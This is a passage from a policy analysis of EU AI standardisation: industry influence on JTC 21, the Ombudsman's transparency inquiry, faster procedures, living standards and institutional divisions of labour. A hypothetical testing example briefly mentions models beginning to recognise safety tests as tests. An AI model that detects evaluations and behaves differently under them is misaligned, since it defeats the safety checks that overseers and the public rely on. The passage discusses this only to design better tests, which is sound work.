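Even if civil society and its allies form a majority of JTC 21's experts, industry makes up the larger share of the committees that decide at least three of the votes.

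### How companies influence a text

A company with offices in several countries can join each country's standards body and send staff to JTC 21 through several delegations. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending comments by colleagues at the same company. Consensus procedures are particularly vulnerable to this, because a chair who sees agreement across seven countries has good reason to think the matter settled.

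Consultants make interests harder to trace. Speakers at a meeting give their name and country, but consultants need not declare publicly who pays them. Some of the Observatory's sources say that large companies hire consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office. The evidence for this is anonymous testimony, which is hard to check because the practice depends on secrecy.

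Companies can also shape a standard by writing the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, explained that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and frame the discussion. The company then has less to change if the final standard stays close to that policy.

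International standards give large companies a further advantage. According to CEN and CENELEC's 2023 figures, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's came from IEC. More than a third of the texts under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of the ISO/IEC texts, and six of those editors worked for companies.

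The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows the strength and limits of this influence. A Microsoft employee edited the international standard and was also the JTC 21 editor for the same subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard. JTC 21 eventually went through the text line by line and departed from it where the Act required.

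The companies did not get their way, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. If the whole delay came after the Commission's request of May 2023, it would account for over 40% of the 29 months between that request and the public enquiry on EN 18286. Some interviewees suspected that large companies cause such delays deliberately to keep the work at ISO. The Observatory offers no direct evidence of intent, and a sincere disagreement about the text could have taken just as long.

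"Big Tech" is also a smaller part of the committee than the 55% figure might suggest. More than half of the company representatives in the Observatory's sample worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter, about 13 people out of 143, worked for American ones. Microsoft and IBM each send four people, and Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, but the rules require heads of delegation to keep to the agreed national position. Small Business Standards, an Annex III organisation, runs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

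### The frontier developers who stayed away

For frontier AI, the problem may be too little industry involvement. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards committees. This fits Corporate Europe Observatory's account, which names Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google, Huawei, Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

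These developers' absence makes it less likely that they are shaping formal standards to suit themselves. It also leaves a committee with fewer people who have trained or tested the newest models, and much of what those people know is confidential. Companies that mostly build on other firms' models could then write rules for work they do not do. JTC 21's current standards cover high-risk systems, so the gap does limited harm there, but it would matter a great deal in a committee on frontier models.

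Frontier developers do have influence outside the standards bodies. While the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models was still in draft, Corporate Europe Observatory criticised the Commission for giving model providers dedicated workshops that other interested groups could not attend, where the providers met the chairs writing the text. Moving the rules for frontier models out of the standards bodies therefore doesn't by itself solve the problem of industry influence.

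### The Commission's defence and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September by sending the Commission's president 13 questions in a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

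The letter relies on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and check the final drafts. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest requires their disclosure. Anjinho found these rulings hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier statement to the Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

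In its reply, the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor but defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes engineers and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. The Commission also pointed to its final review of each standard and to the seven officials who follow JTC 21 as observers. It gives the Annex III organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all standards, not just those for AI.

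These are reasonable points, but the final review offers less protection than it seems to. Officials can compare a draft with the Act, and they caught the mismatch in ISO/IEC 42001. But where the Act's only criterion is "acceptable", they have little to compare the draft with. They also can't easily check the balance of interests, because the committee's platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

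The Commission's case against more openness is weaker. It declined to apply the rules for its own expert groups because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good argument against barring people with an interest, but not against making them disclose it, since a consultant who names a client can still attend. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

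The two sides also disagree about how secretive the committee is. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle and cites the code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of each meeting. The Observatory replies that the same code forbids members to reveal who else takes part. The Observatory quotes only part of the rule, which in full forbids members to use information that is not in the official minutes unless they have prior consent. But the minutes are not public, so the full rule's narrower wording makes little practical difference to outsiders.

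The Commission also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas. In a further letter on 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process. On the Commission's reading, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since its citation in October 2026, and the public has a right to read it. Whether the public may also see how the committee arrived at the text remains an open legal question.

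Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews their standards in a meaningful way, and is working to increase civil society participation. But she also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions.

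The European Ombudsman's office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Observatory lost on whether the Commission had acted improperly but won some support on secrecy. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, and the Commission maintains that the standards bodies' internal rules are their own affair.

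### The conflict between inclusion and speed

Opening the committees to more people could slow them down. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that newcomers reopened points on which members had nearly agreed, and Smith attributes part of JTC 21's delay to its breadth.

Newcomers are sometimes right to reopen settled points, even though this delays the standard. ISO's definition of risk would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody at the international level had challenged the definition until JTC 21 looked at it with regulation in mind.

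A slow procedure also keeps people out. The European Commission reports that the Annex III organisations' main difficulties include how long the work takes and the cost of taking part throughout. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Small charities often cannot pay someone to attend for three years, as a large company can. A shorter procedure could therefore make participation more equal, depending on which steps the standards bodies cut.

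The Commission counts the public enquiry as a safeguard, but under the measures of October 2025 a committee may defer the comments to the next edition. Deferral matters little to a company that has spent two years helping to write the text, but for a group that could not afford to attend the meetings, the enquiry may have been the only chance to change it.

Publishing the minutes, as the Observatory asks, might ease the conflict a little. Before asking to reopen a point, newcomers could read why the committee settled it, and members could more fairly refuse requests that raised nothing new.

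## Proposed remedies: faster procedures, living standards and a division of labour

Most proposals for reform aim to make standards faster to write. For frontier AI, a faster procedure helps only if it also speeds up revisions and the revised tests are better than the old ones. It also matters who controls the revisions, because a body that can change a test within weeks can weaken it as well as strengthen it.

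### Shortcuts within the formal system

ISO and IEC already have two shortcuts. Under the fast-track procedure, an organisation submits an existing standard straight to the voting stages, which avoids years of drafting in committee. The Publicly Available Specification route lets an outside body, such as a consortium, submit its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider both still slow compared with AI development, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the resulting standards.

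The best-known fast-track case supports both points. In December 2006 the industry association Ecma submitted Office Open XML, the file format of Microsoft Office, in a text of more than 6,000 pages. It failed a vote in September 2007, national bodies submitted thousands of comments, and ISO and IEC did not publish the standard until November 2008. The process took 23 months, longer than ISO's shortest ordinary track. Critics also accused Microsoft of encouraging its business partners to join national committees and vote in favour. The text was unusually long and contested, so a short AI specification would probably go through more quickly.

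The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to shorten the drafting stage without leaving it to a company. In March 2025 NIST announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary standards that it makes as thorough as possible before a standards body starts work. According to slides by Dunietz, NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, and submits the text to a standards body at an advanced stage. The pilot targets the right part of the process, since most of the delay to EN 18286 came before there was a draft to vote on.

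The results so far are modest. NIST offered four topics and took up two, public documentation and testing. The documentation draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides templates for describing models and datasets to the public. It came out in July 2026, 16 months after NIST announced the pilot. According to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), comments closed on 16 September, and NIST planned further rounds before submitting the text to a standards body. The formal procedure begins only after that submission.

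NIST's draft on testing was still an outline in August 2026. NIST plans to make it a general framework that does not focus on specific testing methods. That should make the document last longer, but companies will have to look elsewhere to find out whether a particular test is good enough.

### The European measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC took a more drastic approach. Besides allowing publication straight after a positive enquiry vote, they told JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They said the working groups, which normally write the text, would receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.

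Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported that many of the committee's experts strongly opposed the decision, and that critics thought it broke the two bodies' internal rules. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* calls the small group less accountable. It adds that many wanted the work to pause until it was clear how the European standards would fit with those of ISO and IEC.

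CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. The JTC 21 chair also prepared an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). These are real safeguards, but a small group still makes most of the choices before anyone else sees the text, and comments from the enquiry may come too late to change that edition.

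The subjects of the six drafts make this worse. According to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), they cover the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, datasets and bias, where consensus was proving particularly hard to reach. How much bias to tolerate is partly a political question, so a smaller group can settle it faster mainly because it leaves out some of the people who disagree.

There is little evidence so far that the measures worked. The working group on quality management unanimously agreed its draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began the meeting that adopted the measures. The small drafting group therefore played no part in the only standard to have gained legal effect by late October 2026, although the package may have shortened that standard's final stages. The six delayed drafts would be a better test of the measures.

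The effort to speed up the requested standards also delayed other work. ETUC reports that on 30 September 2025 the Technical Board stopped registering proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have completed public enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. Frontier models fall outside that request, so a proposal for a JTC 21 standard on them would have had to wait.

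### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new standardisation law covering all sectors. It estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). That target is still longer than the roughly 41 months EN 18286 took from request to citation, and that AI standard was widely considered late. The Commission may count the time differently, but even with a cut of a third, EN 18286 would have taken about 27 months. At METR's current rate, time horizons double seven or eight times in that period.

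Other parts of the proposal matter more for frontier AI. Companies could use interim documents to support a claim of conformity while a committee finishes the full standard. Under certain conditions, the Commission could also make more use of technical specifications from outside the recognised bodies. Other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. A consortium with a good safety test might then get it into the European system without waiting for a committee to rewrite it.

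Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, and says the existing law has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies. CEN and CENELEC support the aim of greater speed but think parts of the proposal could fragment and weaken the system, according to the Italian news aggregator Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026). They have an obvious interest in keeping other organisations out, but having several bodies write rules on the same subject does make it easier for companies to choose the rules that suit them.

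The proposal would strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with two other business associations, supports the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small firms. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, had already warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. These changes will not help in the near term, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) notes.

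### Living standards

Editors revise a living standard continuously or at short intervals, and three tools keep this manageable. Version control records every change, so anyone can see which text applied on a given day. A short review cycle makes the editors look at each clause regularly. Expiry dates remove clauses or tests automatically, so anyone who wants to keep one must renew it. Formal bodies use weaker versions of these tools. For example, ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and some of its provisional documents lapse after six years.

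The HTML Living Standard, which defines the language of web pages, shows that the method can work on a large scale. A group run by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintains it, and editors often change it several times a week. A change normally needs support from at least two browser makers and tests that check whether browsers follow it. People notice mistakes quickly because web pages stop working.

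This arrangement would work poorly for AI safety. Browser makers have good reason to want a precise standard, since their products must all display the same pages. If a new safety test needed the support of two frontier developers, the companies that might fail it could block it. The editors would also get much less feedback, because a weak safety test breaks nothing that its users would notice.

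BSI Flex, a format from the British Standards Institution, is closer to a formal standard. An advisory group develops the text in short rounds, with a public consultation on each numbered version. But the institution does not regard the result as a full British Standard, so some of the speed comes from giving up formal status.

Law creates a further difficulty. A citation in the EU's Official Journal normally names a dated edition, so every revision has to go back to the Commission. Similarly, when a US federal agency incorporates a standard into a regulation, it incorporates only the edition that the government has approved. These restrictions are justified because if a law automatically adopted the latest edition, a private committee could change people's legal duties without any public authority checking the change.

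### An example: a fixed duty with a changing list of tests

One remedy is to separate the duty to test from the tests themselves. Suppose a standard says that before releasing a model, a provider must test whether it could help an unskilled person break into a power company's control systems. The provider must use every test on the current list and add safeguards if the model exceeds the danger threshold on any of them. A government safety institute revises the list every quarter, and each test expires after a year unless the institute renews it.

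| List issued | Tests in force | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A, B, C | First list |
| 1 April | B, C, D | Someone posted the solutions to A online, so D replaces it |
| 1 July | B, D, E | Models have begun to recognise C as a test, so E replaces it |
| 1 October | B, D, E | No change |

A provider that tests a model in May runs B, C and D, and records that it used the April list. If it tests a successor in August, it runs B, D and E under the same duty. B and D appear on both lists, so the provider can still compare the two models.

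Now suppose the list is an annex to a harmonised standard, and every revision takes eleven and a half months, as the enquiry, assessment and citation of EN 18286 did. The January list would gain legal effect in mid-December, after the institute had issued three more. A provider could then gain the presumption of conformity partly by running test A, more than eight months after the test's solutions appeared online.

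If the standard refers instead to "the current list", each new test counts immediately, but the institute can then make the law stricter or looser every three months. As a compromise, the Commission could assess the rules for changing the list, such as what evidence a new test needs and how much notice providers get, and keep the right to veto a change within 30 days. It is unclear whether EU courts would accept this, because the Court of Justice has required the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

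The arrangement also depends on a steady supply of good tests. If developing a test takes six months, the institute needs at least two in development at any time to add one every quarter. Quarterly revision makes it easy to drop a bad test, but the institute still has to develop a better one. If models can detect every test, the institute will only be replacing one weak measure with another.

### Dividing the work between institutions

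The example depends on a division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend more generally. Standards bodies would keep to settled matters, while AI safety institutes and industry consortia would write the detailed tests. Each would do the work it does best, and closer cooperation between them would leave companies less room to choose the rules that suit them.

Roberts and Ziosi argue against leaving AI standards entirely to newer institutions, which is roughly what happened with the internet. ISO tried to write internet standards through its formal process, but engineers backed newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, and ISO had little success. The internet's standards spread because networks have to interconnect, so a company that ignored them would have cut itself off. AI safety standards, however, deal mainly with harm to other people, and a company can sell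 a model without following any. Firms therefore need outside pressure, which traditional standards bodies can help supply through their links to governments and their established certification schemes.

Etienne Chaponniere of the chipmaker Qualcomm described the same difference at a February 2026 panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). In telecoms, a company can't ship a product that doesn't comply with the standard, whereas AI safety standards tend to trail the products.

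The law can supply some of the missing incentive. On the same panel, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said the company had not invested heavily in standards before but now treated them as a top priority, because regulation refers to standards that do not yet exist. OpenAI, which interviewees had described to Roberts and Ziosi as largely absent from the committees, sent its AI standards lead to the panel. This is encouraging, but a legal duty gives companies a reason to want a standard they can meet, not necessarily a demanding one. A bad interconnection standard harms the network operators themselves, whereas most of the harm from a weak safety test falls on people outside the company.

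Some of the detailed work already happens outside the standards bodies. On 7 August, NIST published a draft evaluation framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments for two months. The framework gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). But two companies with different evaluations may get results that nobody can compare. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft opened for comment on 24 November, covers the narrower question of how to evaluate uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have an AI system's help. Uplift is a central measure for judging whether a model makes an attack easier.

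Roberts and Ziosi found that MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, another consortium, have formal liaisons with ISO and IEC's AI committee, but safety institutes' ties to the standards bodies appear weak. There are signs of interest in closer links. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, told the February panel that best practices for frontier AI should begin to "graduate into actual formal standards". Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's government hoped to get work on testing methods through ISO within a year.

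The division of labour is the most promising of these remedies for speed, because it allows the part that goes out of date fastest to change without reopening the rest of the standard. It also shifts much of the power to whoever writes the tests. A consortium may depend on the companies whose models it tests, and a government institute may have to change course when political priorities change. If another body writes the details, the standard would therefore need rules on who may write a test, who pays for it and how outsiders can challenge it.

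### The code of practice and common specifications

The EU has already tried writing rules for frontier models outside the standards bodies. Its code of practice for general-purpose models took just over nine months, from a first meeting on 30 September 2024 to publication on 10 July 2025. Independent chairs wrote successive drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. The chairs did not need consensus, which is probably the main reason they finished much faster than JTC 21.

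Most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity. A weakness in the code should therefore be easier to correct than one in a cited standard.

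Under the code, a developer of the most advanced models must assess its own safety framework at least once a year and, with some exceptions, update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. The Act sets no such deadline for reviewing the code itself, but requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage a review "as appropriate", in particular as standards emerge.

Much of this speed comes from leaving difficult questions open. The code requires state-of-the-art evaluations without listing specific tests, and it lets each developer define which risks are acceptable. It therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as a process standard. The Commission can question a developer's choices, but the code gives it no common pass mark for judging them.

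Supporters of formal standards object that such speed reduces scrutiny. A consensus procedure protects objectors with little power, whereas the chairs of the code could read an objection and proceed without resolving it. Formal committees often fall short of this ideal, as industry's dominance of them shows, but the concern about scrutiny is important when a text sets how much risk the public must accept. It matters less for a reporting template or a faulty test, where a quick correction is more useful than another year of discussion.

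Scrutiny works differently for common specifications, because the Commission writes them itself and member states vote on them, so elected governments are at least involved in the decision. They give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that extending common specifications to more laws before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty, and says the EU still has to resolve the copyright questions. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, assessed the instrument critically in 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

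For frontier models, common specifications would help most if a committee refused to write a standard or got stuck in a dispute. They would help less with immature tests, since Commission officials have no better tests than a committee does. Under the 2024 text of the Act, the Commission may adopt common specifications only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. As of October 2026 it had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so it could not yet adopt common specifications for them.
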